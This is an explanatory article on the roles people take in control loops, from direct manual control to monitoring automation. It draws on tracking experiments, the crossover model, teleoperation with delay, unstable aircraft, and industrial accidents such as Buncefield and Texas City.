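# Human Roles in Control Loops, from Direct Control to Monitoring Automation

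## Control loops and the places a person can take in them

A control loop is the cycle in which a controller senses a process, compares what it finds with a goal, and acts to reduce the difference. The process is whatever needs controlling, such as an aircraft, a car, a tank in a chemical plant, or the files that an AI agent is editing. The controller may be a machine, like a thermostat, or a person, like a driver keeping a car in its lane. Much modern equipment splits the work between the two, and the operator is the person who has any part in it.

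Operators take four main roles. In direct control, the person senses the process and makes every correction, with no computer in between. In computer-mediated control, the person still commands each action, but software carries, alters or displays the information passing between the person and the process. In supervisory control, the person gives goals or instructions at intervals, and a computer senses the process and makes the rapid corrections. In monitoring, the person watches for failures in automation that runs without further instruction.

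Some engineers prefer a sliding scale for describing human control. *Telerobotics* (2016), a handbook chapter on controlling robots from a distance, puts direct control at one end, where the user drives the robot's motion without automated help, and supervisory control at the other, where commands and feedback pass at a very high level. A scale better reflects the variety of real machines, but four separate roles are easier to tell apart, as the example of a water tank shows.

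### The parts of the loop

*Basic Control Theory*, a tutorial from the steam equipment maker Spirax Sarco, gives the example of an operator standing beside a water tank. Water enters through an inlet valve and leaves through a pipe to other equipment. If the level rises too high, water runs to waste through an overflow, and if it falls too low, the equipment downstream runs short. The operator marks three lines on the side of the tank, for the lowest allowable level, the highest, and the target in between. The target is the setpoint, the value a controller has to hold. The difference between the setpoint and the actual level is the deviation, or error.

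In the tutorial, the operator's body supplies the rest of the loop. His eye is the sensor. His brain is the controller, which notices the deviation and decides what to do about it. His arm and hand are the actuator, which moves the valve. The water then rises or falls, and the eye picks up the change. This returning information is called feedback, and it starts the cycle again.

Machines can take over each of these jobs. The US Department of Energy's *Process Controls*, a training handbook for staff at nuclear facilities, divides the work of an automatic loop into measurement, comparison, computation and correction. Comparison and computation are separate steps because knowing that the tank is five centimetres low is not enough to determine how far to open the valve.

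A loop is closed when the control action depends on the result, and open when it does not. Suppose an operator calculates that an empty tank needs eight minutes of flow, opens the valve, does something else, and shuts the valve eight minutes later. This is open-loop control, which *Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) describes as making a plan and executing it. It works as long as the plan's assumptions hold. If the supply pressure drops during those eight minutes, the tank will be underfilled, and nothing in the plan corrects the shortfall. An operator watching the level would leave the valve open longer, without needing to know why the tank was filling slowly.

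Feedback can make a process unstable and pass sensor noise into it, according to FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to a control textbook. An operator who turns the valve hard at every ripple on the surface will do worse than one who waits a little.

Writers on control do not always apply the terms to people in the same way. *Basic Process Control* (2003), a set of nuclear training slides, lists manual control under "open loop" and adds that the person takes the place of the controller. But a person who takes the controller's place and watches the level has closed the loop. The confusion comes from where writers draw the system's boundary. The Department of Energy handbook calls a chemical feed pump open-loop because the pump cannot adjust its own speed when the chemistry changes, and it does not count the operator who adjusts it as part of the control system. This is a reasonable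 description of the hardware but a poor one of the operator's job, because it leaves out the adjustment the operator is there to make. If the boundary includes the person, manual control with a gauge in view is closed-loop control, and a valve on a timer is open-loop control even though no person is involved.

### Why the controller needs a model

In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) lists four conditions for controlling a process. The controller must have a goal, be able to affect the process, be able to find out what state the process is in, and have a model of the process. The first three correspond to the setpoint, the actuator and the sensor. The fourth is less obvious because it doesn't correspond to a visible part of the plant.

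For the tank, the model is a piece of bookkeeping: what comes in and does not go out must still be there. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Processes and Systems* (2006) writes this balance for a tank that is only filling. With an outlet added, straight sides and a liquid of constant density, it becomes

*A* × d*h*/d*t* = inflow − outflow

where *h* is the level and *A* is the area of the tank's floor. Suppose the floor measures 2 square metres, 30 litres a second come in and 20 go out. The surplus of 10 litres a second raises the level by half a centimetre every second. Now suppose that 20 seconds pass between the decision to cut the inflow and the moment when the flow actually falls. The level rises another 10 centimetres in that time. An operator who waits for the water to touch the line before acting will overshoot it by 10 centimetres, and one who knows the rate and the delay will start early.

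In an example from the MIT lesson, two people fill a large tank, one at the valve on the ground and the other on top with a dipstick. The person with the dipstick calls for the valve to start closing when the tank is nearly full. The pair form a single loop, in which one person acts as the sensor and the other as the actuator, and they use their model of the process to time the call.

Delays of this kind occur throughout a control loop. Leveson distinguishes the time an actuator takes to respond to a command, the time the process takes to respond to the actuator, and the intervals between sensor readings. A controller has to allow for all of these delays but often cannot observe them directly.

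The model can be as simple as a basic thermostat's, which needs only the current temperature, the setpoint and perhaps a few rules about how temperature changes. Leveson argues that a model must contain the same kinds of information whether it is in software or in a person's head: how the variables should relate to one another, their current values, and how the process can change. It must also match the real process. If an operator believes that a full tank is half empty, adding more liquid will seem sensible but will make the tank overflow.

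### One tank, four arrangements

In direct control the operator stands at the tank, reads the gauge and turns the valve by hand. The operator makes up all of the loop except the gauge, the valve and the water.

In computer-mediated control, the operator sits in a control room and works the valve through a computer. The screen shows the water level, and two buttons open and close the valve. The computer turns each press into a signal that moves the valve. The Department of Energy handbook describes a control station with similar buttons, which change the output slowly when pressed halfway and about ten times faster when pressed fully. There may also be a small automatic loop at the valve, where a device called a positioner compares the valve's actual position with the commanded one and corrects it. The control is still computer-mediated because that loop controls only the valve's position,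 and the operator alone controls the water level.

In supervisory control, the operator types in a setpoint and the computer works the valve. A simple rule is to open the valve 40 percent, plus 4 percentage points for every centimetre the level is below the setpoint. If the equipment downstream draws more water and the valve must be 60 percent open to keep up, the level settles 5 centimetres below the setpoint, because only a deviation of that size produces the extra 20 points. Designers usually correct this by adding a term that keeps growing as long as any deviation remains.

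*Boiler Water Level Control System Example*, a textbook page about a controller that runs on compressed air but does the same job as a computer, stresses that the valve's position depends on the demand for steam as much as on the setpoint. The valve can therefore move without a command from the operator. A switch on the panel changes the operator's role by putting the controller in manual mode, in which it makes no corrections and the operator positions the valve.

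In the last arrangement, called monitoring, the plant follows a programme that its designers wrote. It fills the tank, holds the level, changes the setpoint when the production schedule requires it and drains the tank at the end. In normal running, the operator gives no instructions and watches for signs that something has gone wrong.

### Telling the roles apart

These arrangements differ in who makes the moment-to-moment corrections, what happens if the person does nothing, and what the person can see of the process without relying on the computer.

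| Arrangement | Who corrects the level from moment to moment? | What if the person does nothing? | What can the person see without the computer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control: turns the valve, watches the gauge | The person | The valve stays where it is and the level drifts | The gauge, and the water itself |
| Computer-mediated control: presses buttons | The person, through the computer | The valve stays at its last commanded position and the level drifts | From the control room, nothing, unless the plant has a separate gauge |
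| Supervisory control: enters a setpoint | The computer | The computer goes on holding the last setpoint, even if it is now the wrong one | From the control room, nothing, unless the plant has a separate gauge |
| Monitoring: watches an automatic plant | The computer | The plant runs normally until something fails, and then the person does not catch the failure | From the control room, nothing, unless the plant has a separate gauge |

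The simplest test of a person's role is who makes the corrections, but it doesn't distinguish supervisory control from monitoring, since the machine makes them in both. These two roles differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If a supervisor walks away, the plant doesn't get its next instruction, while a monitor's absence makes no difference on an ordinary day. The same difference separates "human in the loop", where nothing happens unless the person acts, from "human on the loop", where the machine acts unless the person stops it.

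"Drifts" in the table is slightly too simple. If the tank drains by gravity, a higher level pushes the water out faster, and the level may settle by itself. With an ideal outlet, outflow grows with the square root of the level, so a 10 percent increase in inflow makes the level settle 21 percent higher. If a pump draws the water off at a fixed rate instead, the level rises until the tank overflows. The consequences of inattention therefore depend on the process as well as on the person's role.

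Control room staff at the Buncefield oil depot in England habitually waited for an alarm before acting. On the night of 10 December 2005, they were filling a tank with petrol. According to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the accident, the displayed level stopped rising at 3:05 the next morning while the tank went on filling. All three of the gauge's alarms depended on that reading, so none of them could sound. A separate high-level switch, which should have shut off the flow automatically, also failed. Petrol began to spill at 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded shortly after 6:00.

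What the person can see independently depends on the plant's design. An engineer can fit a separate gauge in any of the four arrangements, and even direct control does not guarantee a good view, since a gauge can stick and a sight glass (a window in the side of a vessel) can get dirty. An independent view matters most where the person has to judge whether the computer is right. Leveson argues that someone who monitors automation needs direct input from the sensors, because otherwise they would have to rely on the computer for evidence of its own errors.

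An extreme case occurred at the BP refinery in Texas City in March 2005, when operators were restarting a tall distillation tower. They worked its level valve from a control board, using a reading from a level transmitter. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) compares the actual and displayed levels through the day. At 11:16 a.m., the liquid stood at 67 feet, but the transmitter's reading corresponded to 8.65 feet. By 1:04 p.m., the liquid had reached 158 feet, while the reading had fallen to 7.9 feet. The sight glass on the tower was too dirty to read, and a second high-level alarm had failed to sound. Ten minutes later, the tower overflowed into the piping above it, and the vapour soon exploded. The person at the board had a goal, a valve and a good deal of experience, but no view of the tower that could have corrected his model of it.

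A display can also mislead operators about whether their own commands were carried out. Leveson describes an explosion in a US Air Force system after an operator sent a command to open a relief valve. The indicator lights came on, so he left the backup valve shut. The designers had wired the lights to show only that a signal had reached the valve, and the valve had not opened.

### Several roles at once

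A person's role is specific to one control loop, and most operators take part in several. In Thomas's (2018) diagram of an airliner's controls, only the pilot directly controls the flaps, speedbrakes and landing gear, while either the pilot or the autopilot can control the elevators, ailerons and trim.

A pilot approaching a runway may steer by hand while the autothrottle, which adjusts the engines automatically, holds the airspeed. The pilot makes the corrections to the flight path, and without them the aircraft drifts off it. This steering is direct control if cables link the stick to the control surfaces, and computer-mediated control if computers carry the stick's movements, as on an Airbus A320. The pilot has supervisory control of the airspeed, selecting a value for the autothrottle to hold. The pilot also has to notice if the autothrottle stops holding that speed, which is monitoring.

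These loops affect each other. When the pilot raises the nose, the aircraft slows, the autothrottle adds thrust to recover the speed, and the added thrust changes the path the pilot is trying to hold. A pilot flying by hand therefore has to predict what the autothrottle will do next, so the pilot's model has to cover it as well as the aircraft.

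## Direct control by a person

When a pilot steers by hand, the pilot is the controller in the loop, and the engineers who design the rest of the aircraft need to know how strongly and how quickly the pilot responds to an error. Pilots adapt to the aircraft in a regular way, so an engineer who knows the aircraft can predict much of what the pilot will do. Engineers long doubted that this was possible. Before the Second World War, W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan thought a mathematical treatment almost impossible, because a pilot who worked the controls of one machine by certain rules would change the rules, perhaps without noticing, in another. In *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, McRuer and Krendel (1974) quote that objection and answer it with three decades of measurements showing that pilots adapt predictably.

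### Tracking experiments

Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer, made the first measurements in England during the Second World War, studying how men aimed a power-driven gun. He looked for a simple rule connecting the gunner's movements to the aiming error. He treated whatever the rule missed as a separate, noise-like remainder, which engineers call the remnant. After the war, the US Navy and Air Force paid for similar work on pilots, and through the 1950s and 1960s laboratories measured people on many kinds of simulated control tasks.

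In a typical experiment, one operator uses a stick to try to keep a moving dot on a fixed mark on a screen. The dot's distance from the mark is the error. The operator sees only this error, not the separate positions of the target and the process that the stick controls. The target moves unpredictably, so the operator cannot learn its path. The experimenter records the stick's movements and the error, then changes the process and repeats the test.

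McRuer and Krendel's examples come mostly from a professional instructor pilot, who held a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger. The data in the first row of the table come from a relatively untrained non-pilot.

| What a steady push on the stick produces | Example | What the operator's stick movements resembled | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed position | The pitch of an aircraft whose control system holds any angle the stick commands | The error added up over time | 0.18 s |
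| A steady rate of movement | The heading of a car at low or moderate speed | The error itself | 0.14 s |
| A steady acceleration | The pitch of a spacecraft with its damping system off | The speed at which the error was changing | 0.43 s |

The operator's behaviour differs in each row because the process adds up the operator's inputs a different number of times. A car's heading keeps changing while the driver holds the wheel slightly to one side, so the car itself adds up the corrections, and the driver only needs to push in proportion to the error. With position control the process adds up nothing, so the operator has to do it by pushing further for as long as any error remains. With acceleration control the process adds up twice, and an operator who only pushed against the error would reach the mark at full speed and overshoot it. The operator has to respond to the dot's speed and start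 braking early, and this anticipation tripled the pilot's delay.

McRuer and Krendel estimated these delays by sliding one paper trace over another until the two matched by eye, so their estimates alone are weak support for a theory. But laboratories that used proper frequency analysis on many more subjects found the same pattern, and their results agreed well with one another. The pattern fits the size of people's responses better than their exact timing.

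### The crossover model

What stays the same from row to row is the combination of person and process. McRuer's crossover model describes it in one line:

Y_p(s) · Y_c(s) ≈ ω_c · e^(−τs) / s

Y_p is the person's response to the error, and Y_c is the process's response to the stick. Their product describes the whole path from the error to the result. Engineers use the variable *s* to write such chains as algebra. Dividing by *s* means adding up over time, as a tank adds up its inflow, and a component that does this is called an integrator. The term e^(−τs) represents a delay of τ seconds, most of which is the time the person takes to see the error, process it and move their muscles. The crossover frequency, ω_c, measures how strongly the person and process together correct the error. In *Measuring Human Performance with a Parameter Tracking Version of the Crossover Model*, Jackson sums up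 the model as a gain, an integration and a pure time delay.

In the time domain, the formula means that the output moves at a speed equal to ω_c times the error τ seconds earlier. If ω_c is 3 radians per second and the dot is a centimetre from its target, then τ seconds later the output is moving toward the target at 3 centimetres a second.

A crossover frequency ω_c of 3 radians per second is roughly one full cycle every two seconds. The loop closely follows target movements much slower than ω_c and barely responds to much faster ones. The model holds near ω_c, the region that determines whether the loop is stable.

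A designer of automatic controls would choose much the same arrangement as a human operator, but the operator must also consider effort. According to *Operational basis for crossover model conformance during compensatory tracking*, operators trade workload against performance, and the workload of tracking is related to how fast the error changes multiplied by how fast the stick moves.

McRuer and Krendel fitted the model to data for rate control and got a crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second and a delay of 0.18 seconds. For acceleration control, they got 3.25 radians per second and 0.33 seconds. These figures are close to the best that people can do. The subjects were well-trained, highly motivated men who gave one task their full attention.

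### What half a second of delay costs

Take a person with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second, and suppose that a small oscillation starts going round the loop at that frequency. Adding up over time puts the output a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, behind the error. The delay adds ω_c × τ radians, or 57.3° × ω_c × τ. If the total reaches 180 degrees, each correction arrives half a cycle late, so a push meant for a swing to the left lands during the swing to the right and keeps the oscillation alive. The phase margin is the distance from that point:

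phase margin = 90° − 57.3° × ω_c × τ = 90° − 57.3° × 3 × 0.3 ≈ 38°

If the process is far away and signals take half a second to travel out and back, the total delay rises to 0.8 seconds. Keeping a phase margin of 38 degrees requires ω_c × τ to stay at 0.9, so the crossover frequency must fall to 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1 radians per second. This makes control about 2.7 times slower than it was without the added delay.

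Accuracy falls in the same proportion. McRuer and Krendel derive a rule of thumb for slowly moving targets, in which the typical error, as a fraction of the target's typical movement, is ω_i / (√3 × ω_c), where ω_i is the fastest frequency in the target. For a target whose fastest swings take 12 or 13 seconds each (0.5 radians per second), the error grows from about 10 percent of the movement to about 25 percent. In *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay*, a tracking experiment with human operators supported a similar calculation of how delay limits a loop's speed.

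The example assumes that people protect their margin, but they do so only loosely. McRuer and Krendel report that the margin shrinks when the target moves more slowly. An operator facing the extra half second could keep some speed by accepting more wobble.

### When the person does not slow down

If the same operator keeps correcting at 3 radians per second when the delay is 0.8 seconds, the phase margin is 90 − 138, or −48 degrees, and each swing is larger than the last. The loop is stable only if the crossover frequency is below about 2 radians per second. At that limit, one full swing lasts four times the delay, or 3.2 seconds.

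Pilots know this as pilot-induced oscillation. According to *Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, a page from Systems Technology, the engineering firm that McRuer headed, it has occurred in the X-15 rocket plane, the T-38 trainer, and the F-4 and F-16 fighters. It also occurred near touchdown on the last free flight of the Space Shuttle's landing tests. *Analysis of a longitudinal pilot-induced oscillation experienced on the approach and landing* presents flight data in which the pilot moved the hand controller as much as 20 degrees from peak to peak, about once every two seconds. In the simple model, a two-second swing at the edge of stability corresponds to a total delay of half a second. This applies only roughly to the Shuttle, because the pilot was also commanding faster movement than the control system allowed. When a control surface is already moving at its maximum speed, it falls behind the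 stick, and the pilot experiences extra delay just when the stick is moving most.

McRuer (1995), in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Human Dynamic Behavior*, traces these oscillations to both the pilot and the aircraft. The causes include excessive lag in the aircraft, controls that are too sensitive or not sensitive enough, and sudden changes in how either the aircraft or the pilot behaves. Some event usually has to trigger the oscillation. Designers need to know how much delay is tolerable. *Comparison of analytical predictions of longitudinal short period pilot-induced oscillations* describes a calculation of this limit for the Shuttle that combines the pilot's delay and the control system's delay in a single total, so any delay from computers and actuators leaves less for the pilot.

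In the model, the pilot can fix the problem by correcting more gently. This is hard close to the ground, where errors in height or pitch matter most and the pilot's instinct is to correct them at once.

### Moving and waiting

With longer delays, slowing down is no longer practical. A signal to the Moon and back by relay satellite takes five or six seconds. To keep a 38-degree phase margin with a five-second signal delay, an operator whose own delay is 0.3 seconds would need a crossover frequency of 0.17 radians per second, or one cycle every 37 seconds.

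In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) put a delay between an operator's control handle and the mechanical hand it moved. He made the hand as simple as he could, so that it only travelled in two directions and grasped. The operators could see the hand clearly but not the handle, and they had to move the hand to a small block and pick it up. In the early experiments, which Ferrell ran with the engineer Thomas Sheridan, the delay was zero, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds.

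Without prompting, most of the operators made a move, stopped until they could see its result, and then made the next one. Each move is open-loop, and the loop closes only during the pause. Because the operators wait for feedback before correcting an error, the oscillation never starts.

The method also made the operators' times predictable. The number of pauses depended on the difficulty of the task, which Ferrell measured by the logarithm of the ratio of the distance to move to the accuracy required at the end. He could therefore use tests without a delay to predict the time with one. Each pause adds roughly the delay plus 0.2 seconds for the operator to react. If a job takes 5 seconds without a delay and needs four pauses, it takes about 10 seconds with a delay of 1 second and nearly 19 with a delay of 3.2 seconds.

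Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with a more useful arm, one that could move and turn in every direction, as a human arm does. To delay the television picture by 3.5 seconds, he recorded it on one tape machine and played it back on another 26.25 inches further along the tape, which moved at 7.5 inches a second. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and fitted a plate with a hole in it over a peg. Each task had an easy and a hard version, and the students made 360 attempts in all, half of them with the delay.

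All three students moved and waited, although Black had told them nothing about the method and they did not know the earlier studies. The tasks took about ten times as long as they did without delay, though Black points out that the factor of ten is a coincidence of the 3.5-second delay he chose. Total time again rose linearly with the number of pauses. The delay did most harm to the final positioning, the most exact part of each task. With the plate, a smaller hole made little difference to positioning time when the picture was live, but made positioning clearly harder with the delay. The sample was small, but the agreement with Ferrell makes the main result hard to doubt.

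Moving and waiting improves accuracy but takes time, so it fails where time is short. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study of remote surgery, people guided an instrument along a path and began to move and pause once the delay passed about 1.5 seconds. When the researchers then set a pace that left no time for pauses, accuracy got much worse, and some people could not finish within the 90 seconds allowed. A surgeon can usually stop and look, but pilots in the last seconds of a landing and drivers in traffic cannot, so they need a computer to show them in advance what their commands will do.

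### What the person gets from doing it all

Black had switched off the arm's force feedback, which normally lets the operator feel what the mechanical hand is touching. Without it, his students sometimes pressed the hand so hard against the table that it could not move sideways, and went on for several cycles without realising. A person touching the real object would have known at once. The students had also learned to judge depth from the flat television picture by moving the hand quickly back and forth around the spot until it looked right, but the delay made this impossible. In direct control, a correction can therefore also be a test, because the operator sees and feels the response and learns a little about the state of the process.

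Direct control tends to keep the operator's understanding of the system up to date. If an aircraft becomes sluggish, the pilot notices because he has to push harder. An observer may see nothing wrong, since pilots adjust so well that the flight path hardly changes. According to McRuer and Krendel, this adjustment causes stress, takes concentration, and leaves the pilot with less capacity to cope with the unexpected. Engineers therefore ask pilots to rate how hard an aircraft is to fly, as well as measuring how accurately they fly it.

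Direct control also keeps a person in practice. Training raises a person's crossover frequency and shortens the delay. Equipment failures repeatedly interrupted Black's tests, and after each break he had the students practice to regain their skill before he recorded more data. Manual skill fades with disuse, which is a serious problem when automation flies the aircraft and returns control to the pilot only when something goes wrong.

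### What limits the person

Engineers have measured delay better than any other limit on human control. To measure a person's delay, researchers make a process gradually more unstable until the person loses control of it, then calculate the delay from how unstable the process was at that point. They have used this test to study the effects of alcohol, heat, fatigue and long bed rest. The test also shows that some processes are too fast and unstable for anyone to control.

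Attention is harder to quantify. The crossover model's best data come from people watching a single error. McRuer and Krendel call the step from one loop to several enormous, and it was still in progress in 1974. They allow for a separate crossover frequency when the operator sees a display only in peripheral vision. Looking away acts much like a delay. If an operator looks at each of four gauges in turn for one second, he misses a change that begins just after he looks away for three seconds, ten times his reaction delay in the worked example.

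Direct control can be physically tiring. Recordings from the instructor pilot's arm showed opposing muscles pulling against each other even when he applied no net force to the stick. Black's students had to hold the control handle still during every 3.5-second wait, but their hands drifted, and the drift got worse as they tired. Even breathing could spoil a fine alignment. In preliminary trials, longer tasks such as joining nuts and bolts caused so much fatigue that Black replaced them with simpler ones.

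### Where the model stops applying

MathWorks' *Crossover Pilot Model*, the documentation for a software version of the model, states that the model is valid only near the crossover frequency and does not cover sudden steps in the target. The model also describes people who can see only the error. A driver who sees a bend ahead can do better than the formula predicts by turning the wheel before any error appears, as can a person who has learned the rhythm of a regular, repeating target.

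Slow processes fall outside it for a different reason. With the operator's 0.3 seconds added to the water tank's 20-second delay and the same 38-degree margin, the crossover frequency is 0.044 radians per second, or one cycle in nearly two and a half minutes. The operator accounts for less than 2 percent of the delay, so someone with half the reaction time would run the tank no better. The formula omits the factors that matter here, which are how often the operator looks at the gauge and how well they understand the tank.

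The model does not cover decisions. An engineer can use it to estimate how closely a pilot will hold the approach path in gusty air, but not to determine whether the pilot should abandon the approach and go around. That decision depends on the fuel, the weather and the length of the runway, and the pilot has no displayed error to correct when making it.

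## Why designers put a computer in the loop

A person in direct control has to be quick enough for the process, close enough to operate it and free to attend to it. Designers add a computer when one of these conditions fails, or when they expect the computer to run the process more profitably or with fewer mistakes. Leveson gives speed and efficiency as the main reasons for placing a computer between a person and a process. Each of these reasons justifies giving the computer only part of the work.

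### Speed

Some processes move away from their setpoint faster and faster unless something corrects them. The faster they diverge, the sooner the corrections must come, but a person always responds with some delay (0.14 to 0.43 seconds in the tracking experiments). Some processes therefore diverge too fast for anyone to control by hand.

The simplest case shows where the limit lies. Suppose that the deviation *x* grows at a rate of *p* times its own size, and that a controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation as it was τ seconds ago:

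d*x*/d*t* = *p* · *x*(*t*) − *k* · *x*(*t* − τ)

The strength of the correction, *k*, must be greater than *p*, or the deviation outgrows the correction. But if *k* is too large, the late corrections overshoot and cause a growing oscillation, like a pilot-induced one. On the boundary between an oscillation that dies out and one that grows, the frequency ω satisfies tan(ωτ) = ω/*p*. The tangent of an acute angle is always larger than the angle itself in radians, so ω/*p* must be larger than ωτ, and *p*τ must therefore be less than 1. As *p*τ approaches 1, the range of usable values of *k* shrinks to zero.

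A process that grows at rate *p* doubles every 0.69/*p* seconds. A person with a delay of 0.3 seconds can control it only if *p* is below 3.3 per second, which rules out any process that doubles in less than about 0.21 seconds.

This limit applies to a controller that pushes only in proportion to the error. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, cite a more general result: a linear controller with fixed settings that must handle every delay from zero up to τ can stabilise the process only if *p*τ is below 2. Practical designs need a much larger margin, and Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, asks for *p*τ below 0.33. He also says that feedback must amplify disturbances of some frequency by a factor of at least e^(*p*τ), which is 1.4 when *p*τ is 0.33, 2.7 when it is 1, and 7.4 when it is 2. By Åström's standard,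 a person with a 0.3-second delay should not have to control anything that doubles in less than 0.63 seconds.

Anyone can feel this limit by balancing a stick on a fingertip, since a short stick falls faster than a long one. Åström calculates that a person with a nerve delay of 0.07 seconds can reliably balance a stick longer than about half a metre. A computer with a camera that takes 50 pictures a second could balance a four-centimetre stick.

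Aircraft designers have deliberately built planes that diverge this fast. The control engineer Stein (2003) explains that in a stable aircraft the lift acts behind the centre of gravity, so the tail has to push downwards to keep the nose from dropping. The tail therefore works against the wings and adds weight. Designers can reduce both penalties by moving the lift forward, but if it acts ahead of the centre of gravity, the aircraft is unstable and any small pitch of the nose grows by itself.

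The X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, was only slightly unstable at supersonic speeds. At lower speeds the lift moved further forward, and a deviation in pitch could grow at 6 per second, doubling every 0.12 seconds. With a 0.3-second delay, *p*τ would be 1.8. Pitch is more complicated than the one-variable process above, so this is only a rough guide, but Stein comes to a similar conclusion, comparing manual flight in the X-29 to balancing a one-foot stick. In the foreword to NASA's *Sweeping Forward* (2015), a member of the test programme recalls letters from technical experts who thought the aircraft was too unstable to fly.

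The aircraft flew 374 times with computers in the loop, but with little stability margin. The engineers wanted a phase margin of 45 degrees. Stein shows that about 35 was the most they could expect, and the aircraft flew under a special exemption. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, rechecked the analysis and confirmed its main numbers. However, he attributed one limit to the actuators and the control program, where Stein had attributed it to the flexing of the airframe and the computers' sampling rate. Grauer also analysed NASA's newer X-59, a supersonic aircraft designed to make a quieter sonic boom. Its worst growth rate is about 3.1 per second, which puts *p*τ at 0.93 for the same pilot, just inside the theoretical limit but nearly three times Åström's limit.

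Nuclear reactors need fast protection for a slightly different reason. A reactor operator first has to notice a change, work out what it means and choose a response, which takes longer than the 0.3-second delay of someone already tracking a single error with a stick in hand. From the final power surge at Chernobyl in 1986, Stein estimates a growth rate of 1.5 to 2.0 per second, so the power was doubling every 0.35 to 0.46 seconds. With a 0.3-second delay, *p*τ is at most 0.6, so a person who responded that quickly could in theory have held the reactor steady.

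The control rods were also too slow. The automatic controller inserted all three of its available rod banks at full speed, but the power still rose to an estimated 100 times the reactor's rated capacity. By then, neither a faster operator nor a faster automatic controller would have made a difference. Stein argues that an earlier automatic shutdown could have saved the plant, but the operators had switched off the circuits that would have triggered it.

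Bainbridge (1983) argues in *Ironies of Automation* that failures developing within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. International guidance for nuclear plants goes further and calls for automatic safety systems to handle foreseen events on their own for about 30 minutes, according to *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed* (Lackman and Söderlund, 2013). During that time, operators can follow what is happening and have less reason to jump to a conclusion and make things worse.

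The main objection to the argument from speed is that it applies only to closing the fast loop, not to setting the goals. In the X-29, the pilot still decided where to go. The pilot used the stick to command a pitch rate or, in some modes, an upward acceleration, and the computers moved the control surfaces to produce it. Similarly, a reactor's protection system can stop the reactor within seconds, but it doesn't help decide how much electricity the plant should produce.

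The objection is right, but the two jobs cannot be fully separated. Control surfaces can move only so fast, and in Stein's simulation of an X-29 controller, commands only slightly larger than the manageable ones made the aircraft diverge. Designers of unstable aircraft therefore have to limit what the pilot can command, so a pilot who hands the fast loop to a computer also gives up some freedom to set the goals.

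### Efficiency

Many plants earn the most when they run close to a limit. For example, a chemical reactor may yield more product at a higher temperature, but its vessel may be unsafe above 500 °C. Because the temperature fluctuates, the setpoint must stay somewhat below the limit. If a computer can reduce the fluctuations, the plant can run closer to the limit without crossing it more often.

Suppose the temperature under manual control has a standard deviation of 4 °C, and the owner puts the setpoint at 488 °C, three standard deviations below the limit. A computer cuts the standard deviation to 2 °C, and the owner raises the setpoint to 494 °C. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve, the temperature exceeds the limit about 0.13 percent of the time in both cases, or two minutes a day. The plant now runs 6 °C hotter and, by this measure, is as safe as before.

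But the measure covers only ordinary fluctuations. Suppose a cooling valve sticks and the temperature starts to rise by 2 °C a minute. It would reach the limit in 6 minutes from 488 °C, but in only 3 minutes from 494 °C.

The operator has less time than that, because the drift must first become noticeable. An alarm set two standard deviations above the setpoint would sound at 496 °C in the manual plant and 498 °C in the automatic one, leaving 2 minutes and 1 minute respectively. Keeping the alarm at 496 °C after the change would not help, because normal fluctuations would hold the temperature above that level about 16 percent of the time, and the operators would soon learn to ignore the alarm. Bainbridge notes that the computer can also hide the start of a drift by correcting for it.

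The operator lost the time because the owner moved the setpoint, not because of the computer. With the setpoint still at 488 °C, the limit would be six standard deviations away and the operator would keep all 6 minutes, so the loss is a choice. But the owner probably bought the computer to gain the six degrees. Leaving the setpoint alone gives a steadier plant but no extra output, which may be hard to justify to whoever approved the purchase.

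Nuclear plants have followed the first half of this pattern. Lackman and Söderlund report that early plants had large safety margins and ran at constant power. Their owners later modernised them to produce more power and to vary their output, which required more automation. The paper gives no figures for how this affected the time available to operators. In air traffic control, a study by Whitfield and Ord, cited by Leveson, found that controllers had a poorer grasp of the traffic at the high volumes that computers made possible.

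Designing for efficiency can also create a need for control faster than a person can provide. The X-29's designers wanted less drag and weight, and the resulting aircraft diverged so quickly that only a computer could fly it. The chemical plant's operators can return to manual control after lowering the setpoint to 488 °C. An X-29 pilot could do nothing comparable in flight, so the aircraft carried backup control channels.

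### Staffing, distance and danger

Controlling a loop by hand takes attention even when nothing is wrong. If each loop needs 10 seconds of attention every minute, one person can control six at most. If computers make the corrections and the person only checks each loop for 10 seconds every half hour, one person can cover 180. These numbers are illustrative and assume the person does nothing else, but they show why a plant with hundreds of loops would need too many people to run them by hand.

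Electricity grids now face a version of this problem. Supply has to match demand at every moment, and wind and solar power have made supply more variable and spread it over many more sites. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations*, surveyed 15 grid operators in the Nordic countries. The operators reported that keeping the grid in balance now takes more active work, and they regarded automation as essential. They also worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need, partly because they had already dealt with outdated systems and too many tools. A survey this small cannot show how common these views are or whether automation reduces the work, but it does show that people can want automation to help with the workload while doubting that it will reduce their own.

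The staffing calculation is based on loops needing attention one at a time, but a single fault can disable many at once. On 19 October 1989, a turbine failed at the Vandellos nuclear plant in Spain, causing a hydrogen explosion and a fire. As Lackman and Söderlund describe it, the fire melted the pipes carrying the compressed air that moved the valves, and destroyed the electrical cables in the affected areas. Seawater from the turbine's cooling system flooded the reactor building. Each air-driven valve had a handwheel, so the staff could make the adjustments by hand, and they had restored the cooling system by the next day. A company that staffs only for normal running may not have enough people on site to turn the handwheels.

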